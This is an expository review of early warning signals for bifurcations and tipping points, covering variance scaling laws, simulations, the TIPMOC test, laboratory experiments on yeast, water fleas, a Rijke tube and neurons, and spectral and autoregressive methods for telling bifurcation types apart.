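The factors 4 and 2 in the variance formulas have no general meaning. If the fold is dx/dt = ar + bx², with a and b positive, then λ = −2√(abd), and measuring r in other units changes a. The exponents, ½ for the fold and 1 for the others, stay the same under any smooth change in how the control parameter is measured, provided the new measure has a nonzero derivative with respect to the old one at the bifurcation. An example is changing from a grazing rate to a number of sheep.

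The 5-fold and 25-fold rises follow from the exponents alone, since the distance shrinks 25-fold and √25 = 5. The comparison holds only when the distance shrinks by the same factor in both cases. A record running from d = 1 to d = 0.2 before a transcritical bifurcation has the same 5-fold rise as one running from d = 1 to d = 0.04 before a fold.

The ecological models from the previous section follow the same exponents with different factors.

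| Model | Bifurcation | Real part of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pasture, saturating grazing, K = 10 | fold at c = 2.60 | about −0.6√d |
| Pasture, proportional grazing | transcritical at c = 1 | −d |
| Biomass with immigration | pitchfork at r = 0.32 | −2.5d |
| Predator and prey | Hopf at K = 2.6 | about −0.06d near the bifurcation |

The square-root law holds approximately even far from the fold. Between c = 1 and the collapse at c = 2.60, the ratio of |λ| to √d stays between 0.58 and 0.62. At d = 0.1, the recovery times in the four models are about 5, 10, 4 and 160 time units. These times cannot be used to rank the types, because d is a grazing rate in the first two models, a growth rate in the third and a carrying capacity in the last.

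### Kuehn's scaling laws

Kuehn proves these laws for a system whose parameter drifts slowly, and extends them. For one variable, the variance is N/(2|λ|), where N is the square of the noise strength and may change with the parameter. The variance therefore scales as N/√d before a fold and as N/d before a transcritical or pitchfork. Before a Hopf, the variance of both variables scales as 1/d under additive noise, even if the noise acts on only one of them. Their covariance stays finite, and tends to zero if the noise on both is equally strong. Since the fold and the Hopf are the two generic types, *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity* (2013) gives −½ and −1 as the two generic scaling exponents.

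The variance may not rise if N shrinks as the system nears the bifurcation. Kuehn gives the example of an experiment in which people compress a spring with their thumbs, as close as they dare to the load at which it buckles. The buckling is described by a subcritical pitchfork. People who know that a tremor could make the spring buckle may well steady their hands as they get closer, so Kuehn simulates three kinds of noise. With constant noise, the variance rises as 1/d. If the noise strength shrinks as √d, N is proportional to d and the variance stays flat. If it shrinks as d, the variance falls to zero at the bifurcation. The autocorrelation would rise in all three cases.

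Kicks that are correlated in time change the picture too. *Warning signs for non-Markovian bifurcations* (2021) extends the theory to such noise. The simplest case is noise with variance s² whose correlation decays over a time T. The variance of the system is then

s²T/(|λ|(1 + |λ|T)).

Close to the bifurcation, |λ|T is small and the variance grows as 1/|λ|, as before. Farther away, where the noise stays correlated for longer than the system takes to recover, the variance grows as 1/λ². Before a fold, 1/λ² is proportional to 1/d, so the variance in this range follows the same law as it does close to the other three types of bifurcation.

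Parameter drift also limits how close to the bifurcation the laws hold. At a drift speed ε, Kuehn puts this limit for a fold at a distance of order ε^(2/3), which is 0.01 for ε = 0.001. The same reasoning gives √ε, about 0.03, for the types with λ = −d, so their steeper law breaks down farther from the bifurcation. With ε = 0.001, the variance rises about 4.8-fold for the fold and 20-fold for the others between d = 1 and d = 0.04. At the crossing itself, the linear theory gives the transcritical, pitchfork and Hopf a finite variance of 0.89σ²/√ε, or 28σ² for this ε.

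Kuehn also covers codimension-two bifurcations, which occur only when two parameters take particular values at once. Most combine the two exponents. At a Bautin point, where a Hopf bifurcation changes from supercritical to subcritical, the variance still grows as 1/d. Where a fold and a Hopf coincide with separate eigenvalues, one variable follows the fold's law and two follow the Hopf's.

Near a cusp, where two folds merge, how fast the variance grows depends on the route. Kuehn's law gives 1/d when the parameter multiplying x in the normal form goes to zero. If a pasture's K is fixed at 3√3 and grazing rises, the equation is instead approximately dx/dt = r − x³. The equilibrium is then d^(1/3) from the cusp and the slope there is −3d^(2/3), so the variance grows as d^(−2/3), between the two standard laws.

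The Bogdanov–Takens point, where a curve of folds touches a curve of Hopf bifurcations, is more troublesome. Near it the system behaves like a mass on a spring whose stiffness and friction both shrink to zero as √d. The variance of the velocity is inversely proportional to the friction, so it grows as 1/√d. The variance of the position is inversely proportional to stiffness times friction, so it grows as 1/d. In practice an observer measures a mixture of the two, and the faster 1/d growth dominates. In Kuehn's simulations of a predator–prey model near such a point, the variances of both populations fitted 1/d. An ecologist could mistake that for the approach to a harmless supercritical Hopf bifurcation, although the system was about to jump to a distant state with far more prey.

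### Systems with many variables

In a system with many variables, the slowing affects one particular combination of them. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, shows that close to a fold, transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation the covariances take the form

C ≈ (s²/2|λ|) vvᵀ.

Here v is the pattern in which the system slows, with one entry for each variable, and s measures how much of the noise excites that pattern. A variable shows no divergence if its entry in v is zero, and no variable shows any if the noise never excites the pattern. The exponents do not change, and λ still vanishes as √d at a generic fold. Kuehn and Romano (2018), in *Scaling Laws and Warning Signs for Bifurcations of SPDEs*, extend the theory to systems spread out in space, such as a stretch of vegetation.

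The choice of what to measure can therefore matter a great deal. Kuehn simulates an epidemic on a network in which healthy people drop their contacts with infected ones, and the outbreak begins at a transcritical bifurcation. Before the outbreak, the variance in the number of links between healthy people rose as 1/d, but the variance in the number of infected people gave no usable warning. The simulation resets densities that fall below zero, so strictly speaking it lies outside the theory. In his model of a two-protein switch, which starts to oscillate at a subcritical Hopf, the variance of the faster protein rose as predicted, while that of the slower one fell. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), the usual indicators in systems with several variables may appear only very close to a fold, much later than one-variable models suggest.

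### Simulations of catastrophic and harmless transitions

Kuehn's theorems concern idealised systems very close to a bifurcation. Kéfi and colleagues asked whether the usual indicators, computed in the usual way, would rise before non-catastrophic changes in ordinary ecological models. Studies limited to the fold could not show whether the indicators rise only before folds.

The simulations used the models from the previous section: the pasture with saturating grazing at K = 10 (a fold), 5.2 (a cusp) and 2 (no bifurcation); the pasture with proportional grazing for the transcritical; the predator–prey model for the Hopf; and the model with immigration for the pitchfork. Each model was run with additive noise at each value of its control parameter, and 200 points were taken. The standard deviation and lag-1 autocorrelation were computed from these points, the latter by fitting each value as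 a multiple of the one before. The same sequence of random kicks was used at every parameter value, so differences between values came from the model, not from chance.

The real part of the leading eigenvalue reached zero at the fold, transcritical, Hopf and pitchfork bifurcations, and both indicators rose beforehand. In the last three, both indicators peaked at the bifurcation point. At the cusp, the eigenvalue came almost to zero and both indicators rose as they did before the fold.

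With K = 2 there is no bifurcation, yet both indicators still rose, though less steeply than in the other cases. This is because, in the model's equations, the recovery rate falls from 1 with no grazing to 0.5 at c = 1, then climbs to 0.85 at c = 3. By the linear formula, the variance can therefore double at most. With K = 10 the recovery rate also starts at 1, but it falls to 0.19 by c = 2.5, where the variance is five times its initial value and still rising.

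When an imperfection removes a bifurcation, the system can still give a much stronger false warning. In the pasture with proportional grazing and seeds blowing in from outside, the recovery rate is √((1 − c)² + 0.04), which falls from 0.54 at c = 0.5 to 0.2 at c = 1 and then rises again. The variance grows 2.7-fold as the recovery rate falls, but no transition follows.

Kéfi and colleagues conclude that no generic indicator is specific to catastrophic shifts. As van Nes and Scheffer had expected, slowing reflects a system's sensitivity, which can grow before a collapse, before a gentle change of state or during a smooth response with no threshold. A rise in the indicators therefore cannot distinguish these cases. Kéfi and colleagues do note that the sharper responses occurred in the more sensitive systems. They leave open whether a manager should act on such a signal as a precaution when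 both needless prevention and an unforeseen collapse are costly.

Their conclusion is compatible with Kuehn's different exponents, because they compared the direction of the trends and did not fit exponents. Fitting exponents to series like theirs would be hard, because at a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, a standard deviation estimated from 200 points is typically wrong by about 15 per cent.

### Estimating where the bifurcation lies

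Kéfi and colleagues found that the indicators available at the time could predict neither what would happen nor when. A rising variance does not show how far away the threshold is without a baseline, which the scaling laws can provide. If the variance follows a known curve that goes to infinity at the bifurcation, fitting that curve to the early part of the record shows where the variance would diverge.

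Kuehn estimated the threshold in a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, using simulated data and assuming a fold. Fitting A/√(y − y_c) to the variance, where y is the freshwater flux, put the threshold y_c between 0.92 and 0.95. These estimates were close to the fold, which is at 0.964, though the drift of the parameter delays the transition slightly. Some estimates used averages over as many as 1,000 simulated histories, which are not available for a real ocean.

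Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, turns the idea into a statistical test called TIPMOC, for "tipping via power-law fits and model comparison". It does not assume a type in advance. The control parameter, u, stays at one value while the observer takes 100 samples and computes their variance, and then moves to the next value, for at most 50 values in all. From the eighth value onwards, TIPMOC fits the curve

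V(u) = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

to all the variances so far, and also fits a straight line. It compares them by a version of the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, of which the curve has four and the line two. If the curve wins by at least 10 points at three successive values of u, TIPMOC raises an alarm and reports the fitted u_c as the location of the bifurcation.

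Masuda ran the method 100 times on each of several simulated systems, including three of the models that Kéfi and colleagues used. In the table, an estimate counts as close if it is within a tenth of the distance between the starting value of u and the bifurcation.

| System | Bifurcation | Runs with an alarm | True location | Estimate (mean ± s.d.) | Close estimates | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
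| Double well | fold | 100% | 3.079 | 3.010 ± 0.299 | 70% | 0.777 |
| Pasture, K = 10 | fold | 99% | 2.604 | 2.548 ± 0.085 | 91% | 0.680 |
| Pasture, proportional grazing | transcritical | 96% | 1 | 0.997 ± 0.142 | 59% | 0.791 |
| Predator and prey | Hopf | 100% | 2.6 | 2.379 ± 0.118 | 21% | 0.741 |
| 100 mutually dependent species | first collapse | 99% | 0.047 | −0.032 ± 0.195 | 55% | 0.805 |
| Noise with a linearly rising variance | none | 0% | – | – | – | 0.873 |
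| Pasture, K = 2 | none | 0% | – | – | – | 0.425 |

The last column shows what the test adds to a search for trends. The strongest upward trend in the table is in the control, a system with no bifurcation. Its recovery time equals u and so grows steadily, and its variance grows linearly with u. Anyone who relied on Kendall's τ would have rated it the most alarming system, but TIPMOC raised no alarm in any of the 100 runs.

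There are only two controls, though. No false alarms in 100 runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, and neither control has a variance that accelerates for some other reason. The test compares the diverging curve only with a straight line, so noise that grows at an accelerating rate might well trigger it. A pasture with K just below the cusp might also trigger it, because the recovery rate there comes close to zero without reaching it.

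TIPMOC detects a bifurcation much better than it locates one. Its early alarms tend to put the bifurcation point too low. In the double well, where the fold is at u = 3.079, alarms raised before u = 2.4 gave estimates well below the true value, but 90 per cent of alarms came after u = 2.4 and gave better estimates on average. Masuda warns against ranking the systems by their share of close estimates, because the width of the band that counts as close depends on where the simulation starts.

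Correlated noise and irregular spacing of the parameter, applied together to the double well, left the detection rate at 99 per cent but made the location estimate too uncertain to use, at 3.687 ± 3.859. One possible reason follows from the formula for correlated noise. The noise has a correlation time of 1, while the double well recovers at a rate of 8 at the start of the sweep and still about 2.5 at u = 2.7, so over most of the sweep the variance follows 1/λ² rather than the 1/|λ| that holds near the fold.

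The fitted exponent γ should in principle be ½ for a fold and 1 for the other types. One run on the double well gave 0.573, but the values varied so much between runs that Masuda did not try to use them to identify the bifurcation type. The method also needs an indicator that diverges, so it cannot use the autocorrelation.

Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, have since applied TIPMOC to simulated networks of 43 to 217 oscillators that synchronize as their coupling grows. Signals from three to five oscillators performed almost as well as signals from the whole network, but only if they chose those oscillators by their behaviour close to the transition, which required first observing every oscillator in the network there.

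Masuda did not test TIPMOC on measured data. Experimental evidence that variance diverges near tipping points is still limited. The successful applications of variance that Masuda knows of either cover only a few parameter values or rely on a sustained rise in variance with no clear divergence.

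## What have experiments shown for each type?

In a laboratory, researchers can hold the control parameter fixed, repeat a run dozens of times and start the system from any state they choose. Choosing the starting state helps most in telling the types apart, because an unstable equilibrium shows up only as the boundary between starting states that lead to different outcomes. The usual indicators can rise before all four types, so experimenters usually need other evidence to identify which bifurcation the system was approaching, and the quality of that evidence varies widely.

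### A fold mapped in yeast

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew budding yeast on sucrose. The cells break down this sugar outside their own walls, so neighbours share the product, and growth per cell was about 40 per cent faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium, and this dilution acted like a death rate. They used the dilution factor as the control parameter. At a factor of 750, they carried over one part in 750.

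To find the equilibria, the researchers started cultures at many different densities and followed them for six days at each of eight dilution factors. At a dilution factor of 250, the populations always survived. Between 500 and 1,600, cultures below a critical density died out, while denser ones settled at a common density. These two densities moved closer together as the dilution factor rose, and at higher factors every population collapsed, which is the pattern of a fold. The researchers estimated the exact point where the two densities meet by fitting a growth model to the measured equilibria. The model's parameters agreed well with separate measurements.

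The researchers then looked for warnings by letting at least 46 replicate populations settle at each dilution factor and tracking their fluctuations for five days. Towards the fold, the standard deviation more than doubled, and the autocorrelation time, which in theory equals the recovery time, rose from less than two days to more than a week. These results are consistent, since with constant noise a recovery time 3.5 times longer implies a standard deviation about 1.9 times larger. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose more than fourfold, but part of that increase came from the shrinking average population rather than from slower recovery.

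The standard deviation began to rise substantially at a dilution factor of about 1,000, and the autocorrelation time rose markedly above 1,200. Whether that is early depends on the scale. A factor of 1,000 is 56 per cent of the way from 250 to 1,600. It is 75 per cent of the way if measured by the number of times the yeast must double each day to replace its losses, which is 8.0 at 250, 10.0 at 1,000 and 10.6 at 1,600. The experiment gives no lead time in days because each population stayed at a fixed dilution factor instead of drifting towards the fold. It also had far more data than a field ecologist would. Five days are too short to measure a week-long correlation in a single culture, so the researchers could estimate it only by pooling the replicates.

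A separate test measured how large a disturbance the yeast could survive. The researchers exposed populations at dilution factors from 250 to 825 to 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. Populations at low factors recovered, while those at higher factors died out. The fluctuations did not start to grow noticeably until a factor of 1,000, so some populations could no longer survive a salt shock when the indicators had barely changed. This result illustrates Holling's distinction between ecological and engineering resilience.

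Dai and colleagues also tested skewness, the lopsidedness of the fluctuations. Theorists had expected it to grow before a fold because the valley has a ridge on only one side, but it showed no systematic change. In simulations, the change was too small to detect with this many samples, and skewness shrank towards the fold as both sides of the valley flattened. The fluctuations showed that stability was falling but contained no sign of a fold. The evidence for the fold came from the cultures started at different densities.

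### Folds inferred from models

Veraart and colleagues (2012) put photosynthetic bacteria called cyanobacteria under increasing light stress. According to Boettiger and colleagues, autocorrelation rose and recovery slowed as the culture neared its threshold. The evidence that the threshold was a fold comes from models.

van der Bolt and van Nes (2021), in *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, explain the feedback in such models. Strong light damages the cells' photosynthetic machinery, but a dense culture shades itself. If the light becomes too strong for the shade to protect them, cells die, the shade thins and more cells die. In their model, growth depends on the light averaged over the depth of the culture, and cells are lost at a constant rate of 0.4 per day.

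With the default parameters, a nearly empty culture cannot grow once the light intensity exceeds about 365 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, but a dense culture persists until a fold at about 1,050. The dense culture's biomass rises from 6.2 grams per cubic metre at an intensity of 100 to about 22 at 800, and is still about 19 at the fold, so biomass alone would make the culture look healthy until just before it collapsed.

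A collapse in an experiment would not prove that the culture had crossed the fold. In this model, if the light rises from 100 to 800 faster than about 50 units a day (in less than two weeks), the cells cannot grow quickly enough to shade themselves. The population then collapses, although 800 is well below the fold.

Hysteresis is better evidence of a fold, and Faassen and colleagues (2015) found it in light-stressed cyanobacteria in *Data from: Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*. This supports the existence of alternative stable states, which a fold requires. But the cells also adapted to the strong light, departed from the predicted path and avoided extinction. The model used to identify the fold assumes that cells do not adapt.

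Carpenter and colleagues (2011) worked at a much larger scale, adding a predatory fish to a whole lake and using a neighbouring lake as a control. Warning signals preceded the shift in the food web. Adult fish are expected to eat the competitors of their own young, which would keep the predators numerous once they became so. Boettiger and colleagues accept that the shift was a fold because ecologists understand such lakes well enough to expect a sudden transition under this treatment. This is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge from before the experiment. The control lake can show that the treatment caused the change, but not which type of bifurcation was involved.

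### A probable transcritical in water fleas

Drake and Griffen (2010) reduced the food of laboratory populations of *Daphnia*, a water flea, until the populations' growth rate fell below zero. According to Boettiger and colleagues, the populations' variation, skewness, autocorrelation and spatial correlation all increased before the collapse. They present the experiment as an example of a transcritical bifurcation, but Dai and colleagues write that the transition was "probably" transcritical, and that neither this experiment nor the one on cyanobacteria determined the tipping point directly.

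Starting water flea populations at different sizes, as was done with yeast, would show whether their extinction is a transcritical or a fold bifurcation. If it is transcritical, a few water fleas can multiply at any food level that sustains a large population, whereas if it is a fold, there is a range of food levels at which a large population persists but a small one dies out. Extinction alone doesn't distinguish the two types, since yeast and water fleas both went extinct. Yeast in sucrose grows poorly when sparse because the cells depend on each other to digest the sugar.

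Two of the four indicators, the coefficient of variation and skewness, can also rise without slowing, because the population is shrinking. Random births and deaths cause fluctuations that grow roughly as the square root of the population. If a population shrinks to a quarter of its size but still recovers from disturbances as quickly as before, its standard deviation halves and its coefficient of variation doubles. Skewness can increase because a count close to zero has more room to move up than down, which may be why it rose in the water fleas and not in the yeast. Autocorrelation is better evidence of slowing because it does not depend on population size in this way.

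### A Hopf bifurcation in a humming tube

A Rijke tube is an open tube with a hot wire mesh inside and air flowing through it. Sound waves in the tube change how much heat the mesh gives off, and heat released at the right moment in each cycle strengthens the sound. Beyond a threshold, the tube produces a steady tone, an effect engineers call thermoacoustic instability. The onset is a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, so the tone starts at a large amplitude.

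*Rijke tube* (2022), a review of research on the device, describes a study that looked for critical slowing down before the tube began to oscillate. The variance and lag-1 autocorrelation of the acoustic pressure gave early warning both in the experiment and in a model of the tube. Earlier work had already established the type of bifurcation. The onset of oscillation is also easy to recognise afterwards, and the jump to a large amplitude marks it as a subcritical Hopf bifurcation.

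Lag-1 autocorrelation is an awkward indicator for sound because it depends on the tone's frequency as well as on how quickly the sound dies away. For a tone of 150 cycles per second, measured 10,000 times a second, a fall in the decay rate from 50 to 5 per second increases the recovery time and the variance tenfold, but raises the lag-1 autocorrelation only from 0.991 to 0.995. Detecting such a small change takes a long record with little measurement error, which researchers can obtain from a laboratory tube.

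*Early warning signals for primary and secondary bifurcation to oscillatory instabilities* (2026) examined a thermoacoustic system with more than one transition. The system first passes from quiet operation through intermittency, in which bursts of oscillation interrupt the quiet, to a low-amplitude oscillation. A secondary bifurcation then takes it to a high-amplitude oscillation. One indicator, the variance of the autocorrelation, rose well before the intermittency began. It levelled off at the low-amplitude oscillation and stayed level through the jump to high amplitude, so it warned of the first transition but not the second.

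One plausible reason is that the secondary bifurcation starts from a cycle, not an equilibrium. Any slowing would then appear in how fast the cycle's amplitude recovers from a disturbance, and a strong regular oscillation in the pressure signal could easily hide this slowing.

The supercritical Hopf is harder to study in a noisy system because its onset is hard to see. Boettiger and colleagues point out that random disturbances make a system jitter around its equilibrium just before the bifurcation and around a very small cycle just after it, and the two may look the same. (They call this gradual form subcritical, the reverse of the usage here.) Without knowing when the bifurcation took place, an experimenter cannot say how far in advance a warning came.

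### Neurons, and a type read from the data

A neuron that receives enough current switches from small voltage fluctuations to repeated spikes. In theory, this transition can be either a fold or a Hopf bifurcation, and both are common. Meisel, Klaus and colleagues (2015), in *Critical Slowing Down Governs the Transition to Neuron Spiking*, tested which one occurs by measuring whether recovery slowed with the fold's exponent of ½ or the Hopf's exponent of 1 as neurons approached the threshold. The recordings fit the fold better, so they do not add a physiological case to the evidence on Hopf bifurcations.

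Unlike the other experiments, this one inferred the bifurcation type from the slowing itself. Meisel and colleagues present it as the first real-world application of this strategy. The conditions were favourable because an experimenter can set the current precisely and bring the same neuron to the threshold repeatedly, and because prior theory had reduced the question to two candidates with different exponents. The exponent could not have distinguished among transcritical, pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations.

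### The pitchfork is the weak spot

Boettiger and colleagues name experiments for the fold and transcritical bifurcations, but none for the pitchfork. Kuehn's compressed spring clearly undergoes a pitchfork bifurcation, because its equations come from mechanics, but his variance curves come from simulations. There is no measured series of indicators from a pitchfork as good as the one for yeast.

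Many physical systems have a known symmetry, but experiments on them are difficult because no real object is perfectly symmetric. For example, when the hinge of the ruler is bent by one degree, the ruler's recovery rate falls to about 9 per cent of the unloaded value at 96 per cent of the buckling load, then rises again as the ruler bows further. An experimenter who measured only the recovery rate would find strong slowing even though no bifurcation follows. A larger flaw would make the slowing weaker.

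A convincing experiment would therefore have to cancel the flaw first, for example by adding a small sideways force and adjusting it until the ruler bows left as often as right over many trials. An even split would also be good evidence that the bifurcation is a pitchfork, because at a fold, a system that starts near its old equilibrium normally leaves in only one direction.

### How the systems were chosen

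The experimenters mostly knew, or had strong reasons to expect, which bifurcation would occur. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) explains why its experiment used a Rijke tube, a system with a Hopf bifurcation. The tube's jump resembles those in many practical systems, it yields long records at a high sampling rate, and the researchers could vary the control parameter at different speeds and repeat runs under the same conditions. The yeast experiment needed a feedback that makes sparse populations fail, and growing the yeast on sucrose provided it.

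Systems known to have a bifurcation are sensible choices for testing whether a predicted signal exists, because a negative result in a system without one would not test the theory. But they are a poor basis for estimating how often a warning would come in an unstudied system. Dakos and colleagues reviewed two decades of empirical work across many fields and found that most early warnings performed well in the majority of case studies. That success rate is probably too high for an unfamiliar system, because researchers tend to pick cases where a transition is already known or expected.

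Researchers study human epilepsy for its medical importance, though its bifurcation type is unsettled. Wilkat and colleagues found no evidence of critical slowing down before seizures, as the Rijke tube researchers note.

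## Can the warning show which type is coming?

Meisel and colleagues could identify the type of bifurcation from how a neuron's recovery from disturbances slowed in a controlled laboratory experiment. Someone monitoring a lake has one record and does not know how far away the threshold is. Variance and lag-1 autocorrelation cannot identify the type from such a record. The frequencies in the fluctuations often show whether oscillations are coming, but finding out whether the system will jump takes far more data.

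### What the standard indicators leave out

The nonlinear terms, which decide whether a change is abrupt and which the linear formulas leave out, have only a small effect on the variance. Take the pitchfork with noise, dx/dt = −d·x + s·x³ + σξ(t), where s is −1 in the supercritical case and +1 in the subcritical case. In the steady state,

2d⟨x²⟩ = σ² + 2s⟨x⁴⟩,

where the brackets denote averages. Small fluctuations are nearly Gaussian, so ⟨x⁴⟩ is about 3⟨x²⟩², and the cubic term changes the variance by a fraction of about 3sσ²/(2d²). For σ = 0.01 that is 1.5 per cent at d = 0.1 and 9 per cent at d = 0.04, upwards in the subcritical case and downwards in the supercritical one. Slightly stronger noise or a slightly smaller d would have the same effect on the variance.

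The fold and the transcritical are even harder to separate. Measured from its stable equilibrium, the fold's normal form becomes

dη/dt = −2√d·η + η²,

and the transcritical, with the direction of η reversed, becomes

dη/dt = −d·η + η².

A fold at a distance of 0.01 and a transcritical at a distance of 0.2 therefore obey the same equation, dη/dt = −0.2η + η². They have the same recovery rate and the same ridge, and under the same noise their fluctuations have the same statistics. Close to the bifurcation, an observer cannot tell them apart from a record taken at a fixed value of the control parameter, however long the record is. The observer also needs to know how the system changes during the approach, or what the state represents.

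### Autocorrelation before a Hopf

The Hopf is easier to recognise because it has complex eigenvalues. Small displacements x and y in its normal form obey

dx/dt = −d·x − ω·y, dy/dt = ω·x − d·y,

with independent noise of equal strength added to each. Over a time τ, a displacement shrinks by the factor e^(−dτ) and turns through the angle ωτ, so

x(τ) = e^(−dτ)[x(0)cos(ωτ) − y(0)sin(ωτ)] + new kicks.

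Neither y(0) nor the new kicks are correlated with x(0), which leaves the formula given earlier,

autocorrelation at lag τ = e^(−dτ)cos(ωτ).

As d shrinks, the autocorrelation falls at all lags between a quarter and three quarters of a period, because the cosine is negative there. The table compares a system that rotates with a period of 48 time units, as in the predator–prey model at its Hopf point, with one that has the same recovery rate but does not rotate.

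| Lag | Hopf, recovery rate 0.05 | Hopf, recovery rate 0.005 | No rotation, 0.05 | No rotation, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 24 | −0.30 | −0.89 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 48 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

Autocorrelation rises in both systems at lags of 2 and 48. At a lag of 24, half the oscillation period, it moves in opposite directions in the two systems, and at a lag of 12 the Hopf system gives no signal.

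In *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals*, Bury, Bauch and Anand (2020) use this formula to explain results that had seemed to conflict. Studies that found rising autocorrelation before a Hopf bifurcation, including the simulations by Kéfi and colleagues, had used lags much shorter than the period of the oscillation. Among the studies that found falling autocorrelation, they cite the thermoacoustic experiment by Gopalakrishnan, Sharma and colleagues (2016) in *Early warning signals for critical transitions in a thermoacoustic system*. Bury and colleagues recommend computing the autocorrelation at several lags, because an observer who uses only lag 1 does not know in advance whether it should rise or fall.

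### The peak in the spectrum

The power spectrum contains the same information in a form that is easier to read. It shows how much of the variance lies at each frequency. White noise pushes equally at all frequencies, and the system responds most to those close to its own. For a single variable that does not rotate, the spectrum at angular frequency ν is

S(ν) = σ²/(2π(ν² + λ²)),

which is highest at zero frequency. As |λ| shrinks, slow fluctuations dominate, an effect known as spectral reddening. Near a Hopf,

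S(ν) = (σ²/4π)[1/((ν − ω)² + d²) + 1/((ν + ω)² + d²)],

and once d is small compared with ω, the peak lies at the frequency of the coming oscillation.

The width of the peak is proportional to the recovery rate. The area under the spectrum is the variance, which grows as 1/|λ|, so the peak height grows as 1/λ². Halving the recovery rate doubles the variance and quadruples the peak height. Bury and colleagues therefore propose peak height as a separate warning signal. It rises even if the noise weakens just fast enough to keep the variance constant.

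Ecologists call the fluctuations behind this peak quasi-cycles, which are irregular oscillations around a still-stable equilibrium, sustained by random births and deaths. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Quasi-Cycles* that the form of these oscillations also depends on how the noise enters. One act of predation removes a prey animal and may add a predator, so the random changes in the two populations are negatively correlated, but many models treat them as independent. Two models with the same average dynamics can therefore have different variances and spectra, which makes the height of a peak hard to interpret without a baseline from the same system.

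### Fitting the spectrum

To identify the type, Bury and colleagues fit three curves to the measured spectrum: the non-rotating form, the Hopf form and a flat line for pure noise. They convert the fits' Akaike scores into weights that add up to 1, and the curve with the largest weight is the best supported.

One test used the Ricker model, which describes a harvested population counted once per generation. Raising the harvest leads to a fold. Raising the growth rate leads to a flip bifurcation, which occurs only in systems that change in discrete steps and after which the population alternates between high and low counts. The population looked much the same before both transitions. None of the fitted curves is specific to a flip, but because a flip starts an oscillation, the Hopf curve should fit best, with its peak at the frequency of a two-step cycle.

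By step 300 of 500, about 70 per cent of the way to either bifurcation, the correct shape had the largest weight in 98 of 100 runs for both the fold and the flip. Bury and colleagues also compared runs that were approaching a bifurcation with runs in which the parameter stayed fixed. They scored each indicator by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen run approaching a bifurcation scores higher than a randomly chosen fixed-parameter run. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Before the fold, the peak height scored 0.83 and the variance only 0.53, because the noise in the model depended on the size of the population. Before the flip, they scored 0.98 and 0.96. Lag-1 autocorrelation did best, but only for an observer who knew that it should rise before the fold and fall before the flip.

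The real data came from an earlier experiment with rotifers feeding on algae in a chemostat, a vessel with a constant flow of fresh medium. The populations start to oscillate at one flow rate and stop at a higher one, and each change is a Hopf bifurcation. Eleven of the experiment's 14 time series had more than 25 points. The peak rose towards both bifurcations and the Hopf curve had the dominant weight near them, while autocorrelation at lags of 1, 2 and 10 gave no clear signal. In one series from before the oscillations began, the peak corresponded to a period of about 19 days, close to the period of the oscillations that followed.

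The weights show which kind of instability would come if the system's recovery from disturbances kept slowing, and a rising peak in the spectrum is the evidence that it is still slowing. A large weight for one shape is not a warning by itself, because any stable system whose slowest disturbance fades without oscillating has the non-rotating spectrum, however far it is from a bifurcation, and a damped oscillation can produce a peak that never grows. Even with a rising peak, Bury and colleagues can separate only oscillatory from non-oscillatory types, because the fold, transcritical and pitchfork share one curve and the supercritical and subcritical Hopf share the other.

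### Measuring several variables

Complex eigenvalues can also be estimated directly when an observer has records of more than one variable. In *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin fit the equation

Xₙ₊₁ = c + A·Xₙ + noise

to each window of the data, where X is the list of measured variables and A is a matrix. This generalises lag-1 autocorrelation, which uses one variable and a single number in place of A. Over a sampling interval Δt, A equals the exponential of JΔt, where J is the matrix of slopes at the equilibrium. Taking the logarithm of A and dividing by Δt gives J, whose eigenvalues show both the recovery rate and any rotation. A single real eigenvalue approaching zero indicates a fold or one of its non-generic relatives, and a complex pair indicates a Hopf.

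In simulations with two variables, the method gave mixed results. Before a fold, the estimated leading eigenvalue rose towards zero as it should. The autocorrelation of one variable followed a similar course, but that of the other showed no useful trend. The main benefit of the method was therefore that it removed the need to guess which variable to watch. Before a subcritical Hopf, the method returned a complex pair of eigenvalues. Early in the run, however, it missed the rotation in at least one window and returned two separate real eigenvalues, which could lead an observer to conclude that the system does not oscillate.

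The third simulation was of a singular Hopf bifurcation, which occurs in systems that combine a fast variable with a slow one. Both eigenvalues are real until shortly before the bifurcation, when they merge into a complex pair. In this model the leading eigenvalue falls from −0.8 at the start to −2 halfway to the bifurcation and −10 nearly four fifths of the way there, then turns back towards zero. The system therefore recovers faster and faster for most of the approach, and anyone relying on critical slowing down would conclude that it was becoming safer. The warning is in the other eigenvalue, which rises from −127 to −10 over the same stretch. A straight line fitted to that rise tends to predict the transition too early, because the rise slows once the two eigenvalues have merged.

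The method needs more data than estimating a single autocorrelation does, because with two variables it estimates four coefficients instead of one. Hobden and colleagues suggest that successive values of a single record could substitute for missing variables, but they did not test this. Like the spectrum, the fitted matrix describes only the linear dynamics, so it cannot show whether a Hopf bifurcation will be gradual or abrupt.

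### Classifiers trained on simulated bifurcations

Another approach is to let a neural network find the differences. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, trained one on a large collection of simulated models, so training needed no data from the system under study. They report that it was more sensitive than the generic indicators, gave fewer false alarms and predicted some qualitative features of the state beyond the bifurcation.

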